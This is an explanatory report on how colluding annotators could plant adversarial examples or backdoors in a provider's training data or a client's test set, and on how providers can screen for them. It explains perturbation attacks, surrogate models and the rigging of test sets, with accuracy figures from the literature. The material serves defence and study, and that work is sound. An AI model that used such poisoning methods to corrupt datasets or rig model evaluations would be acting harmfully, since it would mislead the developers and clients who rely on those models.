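# Adversarial examples planted in training data by annotators, and how a provider can screen for them

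## How a competitor could reach training data through annotators

Many companies that build machine-learning models pay outside people or firms, called annotators, to label training examples or supply the examples themselves. Whoever supplies training data has some influence over the finished model. Researchers use the term data poisoning for deliberately tampering with training data to change the model trained on it. One way to poison data is to include adversarial examples, which are inputs with small, computed changes that people overlook but that cause models to make errors. These are hard for a buyer of data to catch because each item looks right on inspection.

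Gao, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Maximum Mean Discrepancy Test is Aware of Adversarial Attacks*, describe a hypothetical AI provider that hopes to win a client by modelling the risk level of the client's factory. To get labelled data about the factory, the provider hires annotators in different places. A competitor conspires with several of them to mix adversarial examples into the data they submit. The provider trains on everything it receives, the model's accuracy falls, and the client leaves. The client cares only about natural data, meaning inputs as they were collected, so it has no use for a model that handles adversarial examples well. Gao and colleagues propose a statistical test that compares incoming data with natural data to find out which annotators the provider can rely on.

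They also describe a reverse version of the scheme, in which the client hires the annotators to collect data for comparing several providers' models. One provider conspires with some of the annotators, who slip in adversarial examples that only that provider has trained on. Its model then outscores the others, and the client picks the wrong one.

Gao and colleagues name no company to which either thing has happened, but the motive is believable. Lan, Demetrio and colleagues (2025) showed in *Trust Under Siege* that an attacker who altered 0.015% of the training data for an Android malware detector could get chosen harmless apps flagged as malicious, which threatens the reputation and market share of their makers. Some people already poison data simply to do damage. Landymore (2026), in *Engineers Deploy "Poison Fountain" That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*, reported on a project that asks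 website owners to plant faulty code where AI companies' crawlers will collect it. These examples are evidence about motive more than about method, because neither involves paid annotators.

### Classifiers, labels and batches

The factory model is a classifier. Miller, Xiang and Kesidis (2019), in *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification*, define a classifier as a function that takes a feature vector and returns one of a fixed set of categories. A feature vector is a list of measured properties of the input, called features. Gao and colleagues don't specify what the factory data look like. If the data are photographs of the shop floor and the categories are low, medium and high risk, the features can be the raw brightness values of the pixels, or quantities that an earlier processing step computes from them.

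A label is the category that somebody has assigned to a photograph, and the training set consists of photographs paired with their labels. Training adjusts the numbers inside the classifier to reduce its loss, a quantity that grows as the classifier's answers move away from the labels. This procedure doesn't check whether the labels are correct or whether anyone has tampered with the data, so it fits the classifier to an annotator's mistakes and a saboteur's changes in the same way as to accurate data.

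The provider tests the trained classifier on a separate collection of labelled photographs, called the test set. Test accuracy is the share of these photographs that the classifier labels correctly, so 920 correct answers out of 1,000 is 92%. This is a good estimate of how the classifier will do on new photographs only if the test photographs resemble the new ones. Providers often split one pool of labelled data into a training part and a test part, as Miller and colleagues note. This is dangerous when colluding annotators have contributed to the pool, because doctored photographs end up in both parts. The classifier learns to fit that kind of photograph, so test accuracy may stay high even though accuracy on natural photographs has dropped.

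Annotation work is usually split into small tasks. *Brexit Means Brexit* (2026), a study of political opinion on Reddit, describes one job in unusual detail. The researchers sent posts to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for short online tasks. Each task held five posts, took about 45 seconds and paid $0.10. Eight workers labelled each post, and the researchers kept the majority label. They released trial batches of 200 posts, then production batches of 1,000, so each production batch yielded 8,000 labels from many people.

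To catch a colluding annotator, a provider has to group the work by who supplied it rather than by when it arrived. Forty doctored photographs are much easier to notice among the two hundred that one person supplied than among the thousands that arrived in the same week. From here on, a batch means the items from one annotator that the provider tests together.

### What an adversarial example is

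Take a photograph x with the correct label y, and a trained classifier f. Write ℓ(f(z), y) for the loss when the classifier receives the picture z and the right answer is y. In the definition that Gao and colleagues use, the adversarial example made from x is

x′ = arg max ℓ(f(z), y), over all pictures z with |zⱼ − xⱼ| ≤ ε for every pixel value j.

The adversarial example is the picture on which the classifier does worst, among all those that differ from the original by no more than ε at any pixel. The perturbation bound ε keeps the change small enough to escape notice. Digital images usually store brightness in levels from 0 to 255, and a common choice for ε is 8 levels. Gao and colleagues tested bounds from about 6 to 20.

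*Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* (Fowl, Chiang and colleagues, 2021) shows a photograph of a hen next to two altered copies, with bounds of 4 and 8 levels. The alterations push the picture towards the class "ostrich". This variant of the formula above lowers the loss for one particular wrong answer instead of raising the loss for the right one. A person still sees a hen in both copies, but the network used to compute the changes detects the features of an ostrich.

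Such faint changes can do this partly because an image contains so many numbers. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072. If a classifier's score were a weighted sum of them, an attacker could move each number by ε in whichever direction raises the score for the wrong class, and the score would shift by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. Each change would be too small to see, but their effects would add up, whereas the effects of random noise of the same size mostly cancel out. Neural networks are not weighted sums, but they often behave roughly like one for changes this small.

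The formula requires a trained classifier, but the provider's model does not yet exist when annotators submit their work. The competitor would have to use its own model as a surrogate and rely on the changes misleading the provider's model too. Changes computed on one model often mislead others. Fowl and colleagues computed their changes on one network, and the changes harmed networks with quite different designs.

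### Attacks on a model in use and attacks on its training data

The US standards agency NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, separates attacks at deployment from attacks during training. At deployment, a factory manager who wants a lenient rating might alter a photograph before submitting it, and the finished model would misjudge that photograph. NIST calls this evasion, and most of the literature on adversarial examples is about it. Evasion leaves the model unchanged, whereas in a poisoning attack the attacker controls part of the training data, so the model itself is damaged and can misjudge photographs that nobody has altered.

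The European Commission's *Article 15* page, which contains the EU AI Act's cybersecurity rules for high-risk systems, also lists data poisoning and adversarial examples as separate kinds of attack. A colluding annotator combines the two by planting adversarial examples in the training data.

Fowl and colleagues argue that these pictures work as poison, despite their correct labels, because training on them resembles training on mislabelled data. The altered hen carries patterns that a network associates with ostriches, but its label is "hen". A model that fits many such pictures learns to treat ostrich patterns as a sign of hens, and then makes mistakes on natural photographs. To test this explanation, they gave each altered picture the wrong label that the surrogate model used to craft it had assigned. Models trained on the relabelled pictures did almost as well as models trained on clean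 ones, which shows that the altered pictures still held usable information. This is good evidence for the explanation, but a provider can't repair poisoned data this way because it would need the attacker's surrogate model. How far accuracy falls depends heavily on what share of the training data the attacker controls.

Developers use adversarial training, which means deliberately training on adversarial examples, to make models more robust, but an annotator's poison doesn't give a model this protection. In adversarial training, the developer recomputes the changes against the current model throughout training, so the model has to classify correctly everything within ε of each picture. An annotator's poison doesn't change after delivery, so, as Fowl and colleagues point out, the model is only encouraged to fit those exact pictures.

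### One photograph, four treatments

A photograph shows a fire exit with pallets stacked in front of it. The correct label is "high risk". The table shows what an annotator might submit.

| Treatment | Photograph | Label | What the annotator is after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted adversarial example | Looks the same; pixels differ by up to 8 of 255 levels | High risk (correct) | A model that does worse on natural photographs in general |
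| Wrong label | Untouched | Low risk | A model that does worse in general, or on chosen cases |
| Backdoor | A small yellow sticker added in one corner | Low risk | A model that works normally until a photograph shows the sticker, and then answers "low risk" |
| Careless work | Untouched | Whatever was quickest to click | Pay for less effort |

The crudest way for an annotator to sabotage training data is to label items incorrectly. NIST calls this label flipping and notes that an attacker may have to flip a large percentage of labels to lower a model's overall accuracy. Wrong labels are also the easiest sabotage for a human to catch, since a second person who sees a blocked exit labeled "low risk" will disagree. An adversarial example passes this check because the second person will agree with its label.

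An attacker who plants a backdoor wants overall accuracy to stay high. Miller and colleagues observe that a drop in accuracy could reveal the tampering or make the classifier useless before anyone exploits it. The attacker also needs someone to get the yellow sticker into a photograph that the finished model will classify. The competitor in the factory scenario, by contrast, wants accuracy to drop and doesn't need to do anything more once the provider has trained the model.

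The boundaries in the table are not strict. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (Dey and Islam, 2026) studies an attack that installs a backdoor through labels alone. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, the attacker changed 3% of the labels and left the images unchanged. When test images from one class carried the backdoor's trigger, the trained model assigned 99.7% of them to the class the attacker had chosen. Its ordinary accuracy fell by only about three points. A provider that checked only the images, by comparing them with trusted ones, would have found nothing wrong, so screening for adversarial examples cannot replace a check on labels.

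Careless work is probably the problem a provider will meet most often. In the Reddit study, agreement among workers was 0.746 and 0.710 in the first two production batches, where the trials had led the researchers to expect about 0.80. Several prolific workers had been labelling without reading, either at random or by a fixed rule. They had all met the entry conditions of at least 1,000 completed tasks and an approval rate of 98%. The researchers found them by computing how often each worker's label matched the majority of the other seven. They removed everyone below 0.25 and had the posts labelled again, after which agreement rose to 0.866 and 0.908.

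*Brexit Means Brexit* calls these workers malicious, but describes them as saving effort. Using AI tools is a newer shortcut. Several contractors who helped train OpenAI's models lost the work after using AI tools for it, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Hires AI Trainers, Then Fires Them for Using AI* (2026).

Agreement scores work well against lazy annotators but would do little against a colluding one. An annotator who alters the pixels but labels every photograph correctly will agree with the majority nearly all the time, and may rank among the best workers on the job. If the provider uses these scores to keep a list of trusted workers, as the Reddit researchers went on to do, that list will include the colluder.

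### Where the idea came from

Poisoning was first a concern in computer security, where filters learn from data that attackers can send them. NIST dates the first attacks to 2006, against software that learned to recognise computer worms, and 2008, against spam filters. *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) classifies attacks on learning systems. It separates attacks that influence training from attacks that only exploit a finished model. It also separates attacks that let something harmful through from attacks on availability, which make a system fail in its normal work. In one of its examples, which is close to the factory case, an unscrupulous merchant wants a security system to block customers on their way to a competitor's web shop.

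The experiments used the spam filter SpamBayes. The attack messages contained long lists of common words and were correctly labelled "spam" in the training data. When they made up 1% of an inbox of about 1,000 messages, the filter classified only 47% of legitimate mail as legitimate, down from 97% without the attack, and classified the rest as spam or doubtful. The idea of doing harm through the content of a correctly labelled item is therefore older than its use with images.

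Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, remarked that attackers usually cannot get into an existing training database but may be able to supply new data for it. Annotators are in that position. To test how much damage one poisoned item could do, they trained a support vector machine, an older type of classifier that separates two classes by as wide a margin as it can, on 100 handwritten digits. They then used optimisation to design a single extra training item that would do as much damage as possible. In the runs they show, that item raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%, well above the effect of a randomly chosen wrong label. They assumed the attacker knows the training data, which they concede is generally unrealistic, though an attacker could use similar data instead.

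These results do not carry over directly to the factory. The computed digits had wrong labels and looked visibly distorted (a 7 had straightened towards a 1), so an attentive reviewer might have stopped them. Small changes under correct labels remove both clues but make the attack harder. Fowl and colleagues note that early attacks on simple models often altered only a small part of the training data, while more recent attacks on neural networks have tended to alter all of it. A handful of colluding annotators controls much less than that.

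## Establish what each annotator can change

An annotator can plant adversarial examples only if the provider trains on image files that the annotator has handled. Before doing any statistical screening, a provider should therefore check whether each annotator returns only labels or the images as well.

### When the provider has the originals

In many projects, the provider owns the images, and annotators view them in a browser and click on a category. If the provider stores only the answers and trains on its own copies of the images, annotators can't change the training images, so the provider doesn't need to screen their work for adversarial examples. Annotators can still submit wrong labels or install a backdoor through labels alone, as in Dey and Islam's study.

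Other projects send files out and get files back, perhaps because annotators use their own software or have to blur faces. The provider can compare each returned file with the original, most easily by using a cryptographic hash such as SHA-256, a short fingerprint computed from the file's bytes. Identical files have identical hashes, and changing one byte produces a completely different hash. The provider computes the hashes before sending the files out, keeps the list where annotators can't edit it, and computes them again on return to see which files have changed.

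A mismatch is harder to interpret, because files also change for harmless reasons. Annotation software often re-encodes an image, decoding it and writing a new file. With a lossless format such as PNG, the bytes may differ while every pixel stays the same. Software that strips the camera's metadata also changes the bytes but not the pixels. Every hash then fails to match although nobody has altered the pictures, so the provider has to decode both files and compare the pixels, which should match exactly.

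Lossy formats make tampering harder to detect. JPEG saves space by discarding fine detail, so re-saving a picture can shift many pixels by a few brightness levels, and by more near sharp edges. An adversarial change limited to 8 levels is about the same size, so the provider can't tell from the size of the difference whether compression or an attacker caused it. If the provider knows the software and settings the annotator used, it could re-save its own original the same way and compare the results. It is simpler to discard the returned picture and attach the label to the original. If the job includes cropping or blurring, the annotator can return coordinates and the provider can make the edit itself.

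Perceptual hashes, which programs use to recognise a picture after small alterations, are the wrong tool for this check. *AdVersarial* (Tramèr, Dupré and colleagues, 2018) describes a simple kind, average hashing, which an ad blocker used to find the logo that marks online advertisements. The program shrinks the image to a fixed size and records whether each pixel is brighter than the average. Two images match if their records differ in only a few places. On images from ten news sites, exact comparison with 12 known versions of the logo missed 33 of 41 logos, while average hashing missed 3. That tolerance helps an ad blocker, but Tramèr and colleagues note that average hashing is insensitive to small pixel changes by design, so an adversarial example would match its original. A provider can still use a perceptual hash to pair returned files with their originals when the file names have been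 lost, and then compare the pixels.

### When annotators collect the images

In the factory scenario, annotators in different places collect the data themselves, so the provider has no original to compare it with. A hash can show that a file hasn't changed since the annotator handed it in, but not whether it was altered earlier. Camera metadata doesn't help much either, since a person who can edit pixels can usually edit or copy metadata too. The provider can only compare the annotator's batch as a whole with natural data it trusts.

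Images from the web fall in between. The provider may find a public copy to use instead of the annotator's file, but that copy may not be clean either. Tao, Feng and colleagues (2020) point out in *With False Friends Like These, Who Can Notice Mistakes?* that many practitioners gather images from the internet, where malicious users may have altered them. Careful checking can remove wrong labels, but subtle changes to the images will usually survive it.

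| How the data arrive | What a colluder can alter | What the provider can compare |
|---|---|---|
| Provider sends images, takes back labels only | Labels | Other annotators' labels |
| Provider sends images, takes back files and labels | Labels, pixels | Its own originals |
| Provider sends images for cropping or blurring | Labels, pixels, the edit itself | Its own originals, after repeating the edit |
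| Annotator finds images on the web | Labels, pixels, choice of images | A public copy, if there is one |
| Annotator takes the photographs | Labels, pixels, choice of scenes | Trusted data of the same kind |
| Annotator rates a model's answers | Ratings | Other annotators' ratings |

An annotator's role can change during a project. A provider that is short of photos of blocked exits may ask someone who has only been labelling to take a few more, and from then on that annotator can alter pixels.

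### What the competitor needs

Even where annotators can alter pixels, the competitor needs people willing to collude, a surrogate model, changes that work on a model it has never seen, and a large enough share of the training data.

Gao and colleagues assume that attackers can obtain a classifier trained on natural data of the right kind. This seems reasonable for the factory, because a company competing for the same client probably has similar data or can collect some.

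Changes computed on the surrogate must then affect the provider's model, a property called transferability. The usual explanation is that networks trained on similar data come to rely on many of the same patterns. According to *SoK* (Duddu, He and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attackers who help one another, adversarial examples transfer best when the attacker's data overlaps with the target's training data, or at least has a similar distribution, and when the surrogate resembles the target in behaviour and architecture. Colluding annotators can help with the data, because they hold part of the training set and know the provider's instructions and category definitions. A provider that suspects collusion should assume that the competitor has seen all of this.

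The competitor is in a better position if the provider is updating a model already in use, because the competitor can query the old version and train a surrogate on its answers. Duddu and colleagues did this with a CIFAR-10 classifier and a surrogate of a different architecture. The surrogate matched the target's answers on about 79% of test images after 2,500 queries and about 90% after 25,000. These figures show that a decent surrogate takes few queries to train, but Duddu and colleagues didn't measure how well adversarial examples carried over between the two models.

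Suppose 50 annotators supply 200 photographs each. Three colluders who alter everything they submit would alter 600 of the 10,000 photographs, or 6% of the data. If they alter only a fifth of their photographs to avoid notice, that share drops to 1.2%.

How much data an attacker must tamper with depends on their goal. *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning* (Anand, 2026) reports a finding by the Alan Turing Institute, the AI Security Institute and Anthropic that 250 tampered documents can create a backdoor in a large language model. Applying that number to the factory would be a mistake. A backdoor links a response to a rare trigger, and hardly anything in the natural data contradicts that link. An attacker who wants to lower overall accuracy has to counteract the effect of all the natural photographs in the training set.

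### What coordination adds

Sabotage by several annotators can do more harm if they all push the model in the same direction. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2025), in *Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms*, give a theory of this. In their setting N people each supply one record, consisting of features and a label, and n of them agree on a common rule for changing their records. One possible aim is to make the classifier attach a chosen label to every record that shows a chosen pattern. Leaving out allowances for sampling error and for classifiers that don't simply follow frequencies, the group succeeds with a pattern when

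(n/N) · p > ((N − n)/N) · Δ.

Here p is the fraction of the group's altered records that combine the pattern with the chosen label. Among unaltered records with the pattern, Δ is the number with the most common other label minus the number with the chosen label, divided by the number of all unaltered records, with or without the pattern. The left side measures how strongly the group's records push the classifier toward the chosen label, and the right side measures how strongly everyone else's records push it away from that label.

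Gauthier and colleagues also consider a group that can change features but not labels, roughly like colluding annotators who keep their labels correct to avoid suspicion. Only members whose true label is the chosen one can put the pattern in their records, and the others keep it out of theirs. If a quarter of the members have that label, p falls to about a quarter of what it would otherwise be. A provider that checks labels carefully can therefore weaken this attack considerably, even if it never checks the features.

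A simulation tested the theory on a platform with a million records of cars, each rated from "Excellent" to "Poor", where the group was lobbying against certain SUVs. The theory guaranteed a substantial effect once about 10% of participants had joined. In the simulation, just under 5% were enough to plant a new rating, and about 3% were enough to stop the classifier from assigning "Excellent".

Members can also pool their records to estimate in advance whether the plan will work. The sampling error shrinks with the square root of the group's size, so quadrupling the group halves the error. Gauthier and colleagues infer that larger platforms may be more vulnerable, since the same percentage of participants makes a larger group.

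The percentages should not be applied to photographs, because the simulated cars had only a few features with a few possible values each, nobody had to keep the changes imperceptible, and the group wanted to create a particular association rather than lower overall accuracy. The competitor in the factory scenario also has less to gain from pooling, because it can study its own data. Coordination mostly gives it volume and a common direction. Colluders can all submit changes computed on the same surrogate model, whereas careless annotators make varied errors that partly cancel out.

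Duddu and colleagues use "collusion" in a different sense, for attackers who use the results of one attack to improve another. For instance, an attacker who queries a model to find adversarial examples collects questions and answers that another attacker could use to copy the model. The two could share the cost, or one could sell the results to the other. In one experiment, an attacker tried to tell whether men made up 45% or 55% of a set of training photographs. The attacker was right about 70% of the time when working alone, and at least 98% of the time when using copies of the model that a partner had extracted.

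The framework covers poisoning only as a first step that makes later attacks easier. It leaves out the order that matters most here, in which a competitor first copies a provider's current model and then uses the copy to prepare poisoned training data for the next one.

### Rigging a client's test set

In the reverse scheme that Gao and colleagues describe, annotators plant adversarial examples in a client's test set, and a conspiring provider wins the client's comparison because only its model was trained on them. Suppose an honest provider's model classifies 92% of natural photographs correctly and the conspirator's model 88%. Annotators replace 100 of the 1,000 test photographs with adversarial examples, of which the honest model gets 10% right and the conspirator's model 95%. The honest model now scores 0.9 × 92 + 0.1 × 10 = 83.8%, and the conspirator's scores 0.9 × 88 + 0.1 × 95 = 88.7%.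 With these figures, the worse model wins once adversarial examples make up more than about 4.5% of the test set.

Tao and colleagues study a related attack that makes one model look better without needing to harm the others. They start with a picture that the model gets wrong and change it slightly so that the model answers correctly. They call the result a hypocritical example, the reverse of an adversarial one. The attacker minimises the loss within the perturbation bound instead of maximising it. A conspiring provider has full access to its own model, so it doesn't need a surrogate, and the changes don't have to transfer between models.

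Small changes to test images can greatly raise a network's measured accuracy. Tao and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 with 90% noisy labels, and it classified only 9.8% of unaltered test images correctly, about the same as guessing. After they changed the test images by at most 8 brightness levels, it scored 100%. Altering the images also raised the accuracy of a simple, untrained network from 8.6% to 99.6%.

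A network trained on poisoned images scored 11% on unaltered test images and 100% on altered ones. In the original factory scenario, if the attacker can also alter the test set, the drop in accuracy may not show up until the client is using the model. This weakens a common objection to attacks on overall accuracy, which is that the victim will notice the drop when testing the model.

However, Tao and colleagues altered every test image, while a few annotators control only some of them. In the example above, if the 100 planted photographs gave the conspirator's model a perfect score on those photographs and left its rival unaffected, the model would reach 89.2% overall and still lose to the rival's 92%. Winning would require planting more than a third of the test set. Gao and colleagues' version has more effect per photograph because it also lowers the rivals' scores, but it requires the changes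 to transfer to the rivals' models. Tao and colleagues leave open how well hypocritical examples transfer. If they transfer well, they could raise the rivals' scores too and defeat their purpose.

An annotator could help the conspirator without altering anything, by sending it copies of the natural test photographs to train on. This would help about as much as hypocritical examples, and comparing pixels or distributions would not reveal it.

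Tao and colleagues tested several ways to make models less susceptible. Adversarial training helped somewhat, but the accuracy of an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model still rose from 84% on unaltered images to 97% on altered ones. For another type of network, they could prove that nearly half of its errors could not be hidden by any change within the bound. These methods are of little use to the client, who has to protect the test set instead, because a dishonest provider decides how to train its own model.

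The client has one advantage over a provider that screens training data, because it can compare several separately built models. It can break down each model's score by the annotator who supplied the photographs. If one annotator altered half of a batch, then on the figures above the honest model would score 51% on that batch and the conspirator's model about 92%, although the honest model is better on everybody else's. The client can use a gap like this to decide which photographs to examine, but it isn't proof, since a model may be better suited to one site. To settle the matter fairly, the client can test the models on photographs that it took itself and showed to no annotator or provider. Such photographs are also the best protection against leaks.

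### Reported cases

A search of news coverage from 2026 found no public case of a competitor paying annotators to plant adversarial examples in training data or in a test set. In the closest case, reported in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026), a contractor who had worked on models for various AI companies admitted to sometimes choosing the worst responses on purpose to sabotage the training. The contractor doubted that it made much difference, since hundreds of other people were also rating. Nobody had paid for the sabotage. Screening inputs would not have caught it, because the contractor could change only ratings.

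Cox also reports that, according to an internal document, a single OpenAI project can include more than ten thousand contractors, some of whom review the work of others. Reviewers look for signs of shortcuts, such as repetitive wording and suspiciously fast work, but a careful colluder need not show any of these.

Insiders have also turned against the industry for reasons other than money. Landymore cites a source who says that the people behind Poison Fountain, a campaign to feed faulty code to AI companies' web crawlers, work for major US AI companies. They consider machine intelligence a threat to humanity and want to damage it. The campaign works through public websites, but people with such views could also be working as annotators.

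Companies make changes that users can't see in order to defeat other people's software. Tramèr and colleagues report that Facebook repeatedly rewrote the hidden code behind its "Sponsored" captions so that ad blockers would fail to recognise them. But Facebook was changing its own pages, which is very different from bribing annotators.

The lack of a public case is only weak evidence that the attack is rare. A provider that discovered an attack would have good reason to hide it from its clients. Many victims would never find out, because the photographs and labels look right and disappointing accuracy has many ordinary causes.

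## Estimate the loss of test accuracy

Gao and colleagues write that if the training data contain adversarial examples, test accuracy "will drop". They cite Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, which is about developers who train on adversarial examples on purpose. Experiments with planted examples are better evidence. They show that accuracy collapses when every training image is poisoned, but usually falls by only a percentage point or two when a fifth of them are. However, poison concentrated on one category can ruin the model's accuracy on that category while hardly changing its overall accuracy.

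### When the developer adds the adversarial examples

Zhang and colleagues study a conflict between two goals. A classifier's natural error is the share of natural inputs that it gets wrong. Its robust error is the share for which it gets the input itself wrong or some small change, within the bound ε, makes it answer wrongly. The two are related by

robust error = natural error + boundary error,

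where the boundary error is the share of inputs that the classifier gets right but that lie within ε of a point where its answer changes.

A toy example shows how the goals can conflict. Each input is a number between 0 and 1, and the correct label switches between positive and negative every time the number grows by ε. A classifier that has learned this pattern makes no natural errors, but a change of ε can always move an input into an interval with the other label, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that labels every input positive is wrong half the time, but no change to the input can alter its output, so its robust error is only 50%. A developer who cares only about robust error would pick the second classifier, although it is no better than guessing on natural inputs.

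Zhang and colleagues' training method, TRADES, lets the developer balance natural accuracy against robustness by adjusting the penalty for answers that change within ε. On CIFAR-10, a large network reached 95.29% natural accuracy with normal training, 88.64% with a light penalty and 84.92% with a heavier one. On handwritten digits, an easier task, a fiftyfold increase in the penalty lowered natural accuracy only from 99.41% to 99.16%.

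The developer accepted the loss of 7 to 10 points on CIFAR-10 in exchange for robustness. TRADES is a form of adversarial training, whereas the provider trains normally on an annotator's fixed pictures, so it can't estimate its own loss of accuracy from the paper.

Training on adversarial examples can even raise natural accuracy. In *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*, Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019) trained networks on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. Their method, AdvProp, raised the accuracy of a large network called EfficientNet-B7 from 84.5% to 85.2%. Many image networks contain normalisation layers, which rescale the numbers passing through them using the average and spread of the images in the current group. Natural and adversarial images have different averages and spreads inside the network, so mixing them distorts the rescaling.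 AdvProp avoids this by giving the adversarial images their own normalisation layers, which it drops after training.

Without the separate layers, the effect varied by network. Plain mixing lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by 3.2 points, while AdvProp raised it by 0.4. But plain mixing raised EfficientNet-B7's accuracy to 85.1%, almost as high as AdvProp did. Xie and colleagues think earlier studies found only harm because they used weaker networks and larger perturbations.

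A provider can't use AdvProp to benefit from poisoned images. It would have to know which images were adversarial, and if it knew that, it could discard them. AdvProp also keeps the natural original of every image in the training set, whereas a colluding annotator submits only the altered copy. Still, the two papers show that Gao and colleagues' claim isn't true of adversarial examples in general. Their effect depends on how they enter the training set and what else is in it.

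### When every training image is poisoned

To test planted adversarial examples, Fowl and colleagues altered all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images by at most 8 brightness levels, kept the correct labels, and trained new networks on the altered images in the normal way. The attacker in this set-up knows nothing about the victim's network design, starting values or training routine. The table gives the accuracy of one network, ResNet-18, on natural test images.

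| Training images | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Natural | 94.56% |
| With random noise of up to 8 levels | 90.52% |
| Adversarial, up to 4 levels | 40.14% |
| Adversarial, up to 8 levels | 6.25% |

The last network did worse than guessing, which would score 10%. Random noise of the same size lowered accuracy by only four points, so the harm comes from the pattern of the changes, not their size. Four other network designs scored between 6% and 11% when trained on the same poisoned data. When Fowl and colleagues also varied the design of the surrogate, accuracy stayed between 6% and 24% in all 25 pairings they tried. A provider therefore gets little protection from using a network design that the competitor doesn't expect. On ImageNet, accuracy fell from 66.56% to 36.63% with one version of the attack and to 1.45% with another.

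The network that Fowl and colleagues trained on poisoned images classified 99.99% of those images correctly, but only 6.16% of the unaltered originals. The network did learn from the poisoned data, but it learned to rely on something that the altered images contained and the originals lacked.

To check that the network had learned another class's features under the wrong label, the researchers altered every image of a given class towards the same other class. A network trained on images of dogs altered towards "cat" then classified unaltered images of cats as dogs, because it had learned to associate cat features with the label "dog".

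The relabelling experiment supports the same explanation. When Fowl and colleagues relabelled the poisoned images with the surrogate's full set of probabilities, accuracy on natural images rose from 6.25% to 75.69%. When they used only the surrogate's most probable label, accuracy reached 78.98%. They describe this as performing "almost as well" as training on clean images, which is generous for a gap of more than 15 points. Still, the recovery is large for a change of labels alone.

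The recovery might also come from the surrogate's labels, which reveal something about how it divides up images. A new network might learn from that whatever the images show. To test this, Fowl and colleagues had the same surrogate label photographs of house numbers, which have nothing to do with the CIFAR-10 classes. A network trained on these reached 30.19% accuracy. The labels therefore carry some information, but most of the recovery must come from features in the altered images.

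In a further test, they removed every picture of a cat from the relabelled training set. The network still learned to recognise cats in natural pictures, because it had been trained on pictures of other things that the surrogate classified as cats.

### When most of the images are natural

Any provider in the factory scenario would receive at least some clean data. Researchers usually let the attacker alter all the training data because they have a different use in mind. For example, a social media company might alter its users' photographs before publishing them, so that anyone who copies them gets useless training data.

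To estimate the damage that a few colluding annotators can do, it helps to split the lost accuracy into two parts. Suppose that a provider pays for a full set of images and some of them turn out to be poisoned. Then

total loss = (accuracy with a full natural set − accuracy with the natural part alone) + (accuracy with the natural part alone − accuracy with the mixture).

The first bracket is the accuracy lost from having fewer good images. The provider would lose this even if it found and deleted every poisoned image. The second is the additional accuracy lost from training on the poisoned images. Detecting and deleting them without replacing them can recover only this second loss.

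Fowl and colleagues measured the quantities needed to calculate both parts. A negative value in the last column means that adding the poisoned images improved test accuracy.

| Data set | Share poisoned | Natural part alone | Mixture | Points lost to fewer good images | Points lost to the poison itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 20% | 93.90% | 93.65% | 0.66 | 0.25 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50% | 92.48% | 92.20% | 2.08 | 0.28 |
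| CIFAR-10 | 80% | 87.90% | 88.23% | 6.66 | −0.33 |
| CIFAR-10 | 90% | 82.30% | 85.34% | 12.26 | −3.04 |
| ImageNet | 20% | 64.65% | 63.95% | 1.05 | 0.70 |
| ImageNet | 50% | 62.79% | 61.20% | 2.91 | 1.59 |
| ImageNet | 80% | 53.48% | 54.24% | 12.22 | −0.76 |
| ImageNet | 90% | 45.18% | 47.81% | 20.52 | −2.63 |

(The full natural sets gave 94.56% on CIFAR-10 and 65.70% on ImageNet, where Fowl and colleagues used a shorter training run for these comparisons.)

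If 50 annotators each supply 1,000 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images and 10 of them alter everything they submit, test accuracy falls from 94.56% to 93.65%, a loss of 0.91 points. Having 40,000 good images instead of 50,000 accounts for 0.66 points, and training on the altered images accounts for the other 0.25. The stated uncertainty of each accuracy figure is below 0.1 point, so the 0.25-point loss is small but probably real. A perfect detector would recover only those 0.25 points unless the provider also replaced the removed images with good ones.

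If only three of the 50 annotators, who account for 6% of the data, collude, the total loss would be roughly 0.3 points, assuming the loss grows in proportion to their share of the data.

A client who compares two providers on a test set of 1,000 photographs would often be unable to tell the poisoned model from a clean one. A loss of 0.91 points is about nine more misclassified photographs, and at an accuracy of about 94%, the chance selection of test photographs can move the result by about 1.5 points in either direction. Gao and colleagues are right about the direction of the effect, but a client is unlikely to leave over a drop this small unless a rival's model is almost equally good.

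Losing the same share of training data lowers accuracy more when the provider has less data. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 rises steeply at first and then levels off, from 82.30% with 5,000 natural images to 87.90% with 10,000 and 94.56% with 50,000. If the factory project has 10,000 photographs and follows the same curve, losing a fifth of them would lower accuracy by about 1.8 points, nearly three times the drop from losing a fifth of 50,000. The provider can measure this on its own task without making any poison, by training once on all of its trusted data and once on a random 80%, then comparing the results.

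The last rows for each data set show that even a small share of natural images prevents most of the loss of accuracy. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 85.34% with 90% of the training data poisoned and 6.25% with all of it poisoned. Other researchers have found the same pattern. In *Efficient Availability Attacks against Supervised and Contrastive Learning Simultaneously* (2024), three attacks left accuracy at 76% to 84% when 5% of the images were natural, and at 88% to 91% when 20% were.

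A likely reason is that training on natural images corrects what the network wrongly learns from the poisoned ones. A network that has learned to read ostrich patterns as "hen" will misclassify the natural ostriches in its training set, and training pushes it to fix this. If the set has no natural ostriches, nothing corrects the mistake. The poisoned images also still have correct labels, since an altered picture labeled "hen" does show a hen. This may be why they slightly improve accuracy when natural images are very scarce.

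### Newer attacks and pretrained models

In *Beyond Full Poisoning*, Zhe and Sakuma (2024) tried to get around this weakness by designing an attack for training sets that are partly natural. When they changed 20% of the images by up to 8 brightness levels, CIFAR-10 accuracy was 93.5%, compared with 94.2% for clean data. On three other data sets, the loss was between 0.7 and 1.8 points. These results are close to those of Fowl and colleagues, even though Zhe and Sakuma designed their attack for this setting.

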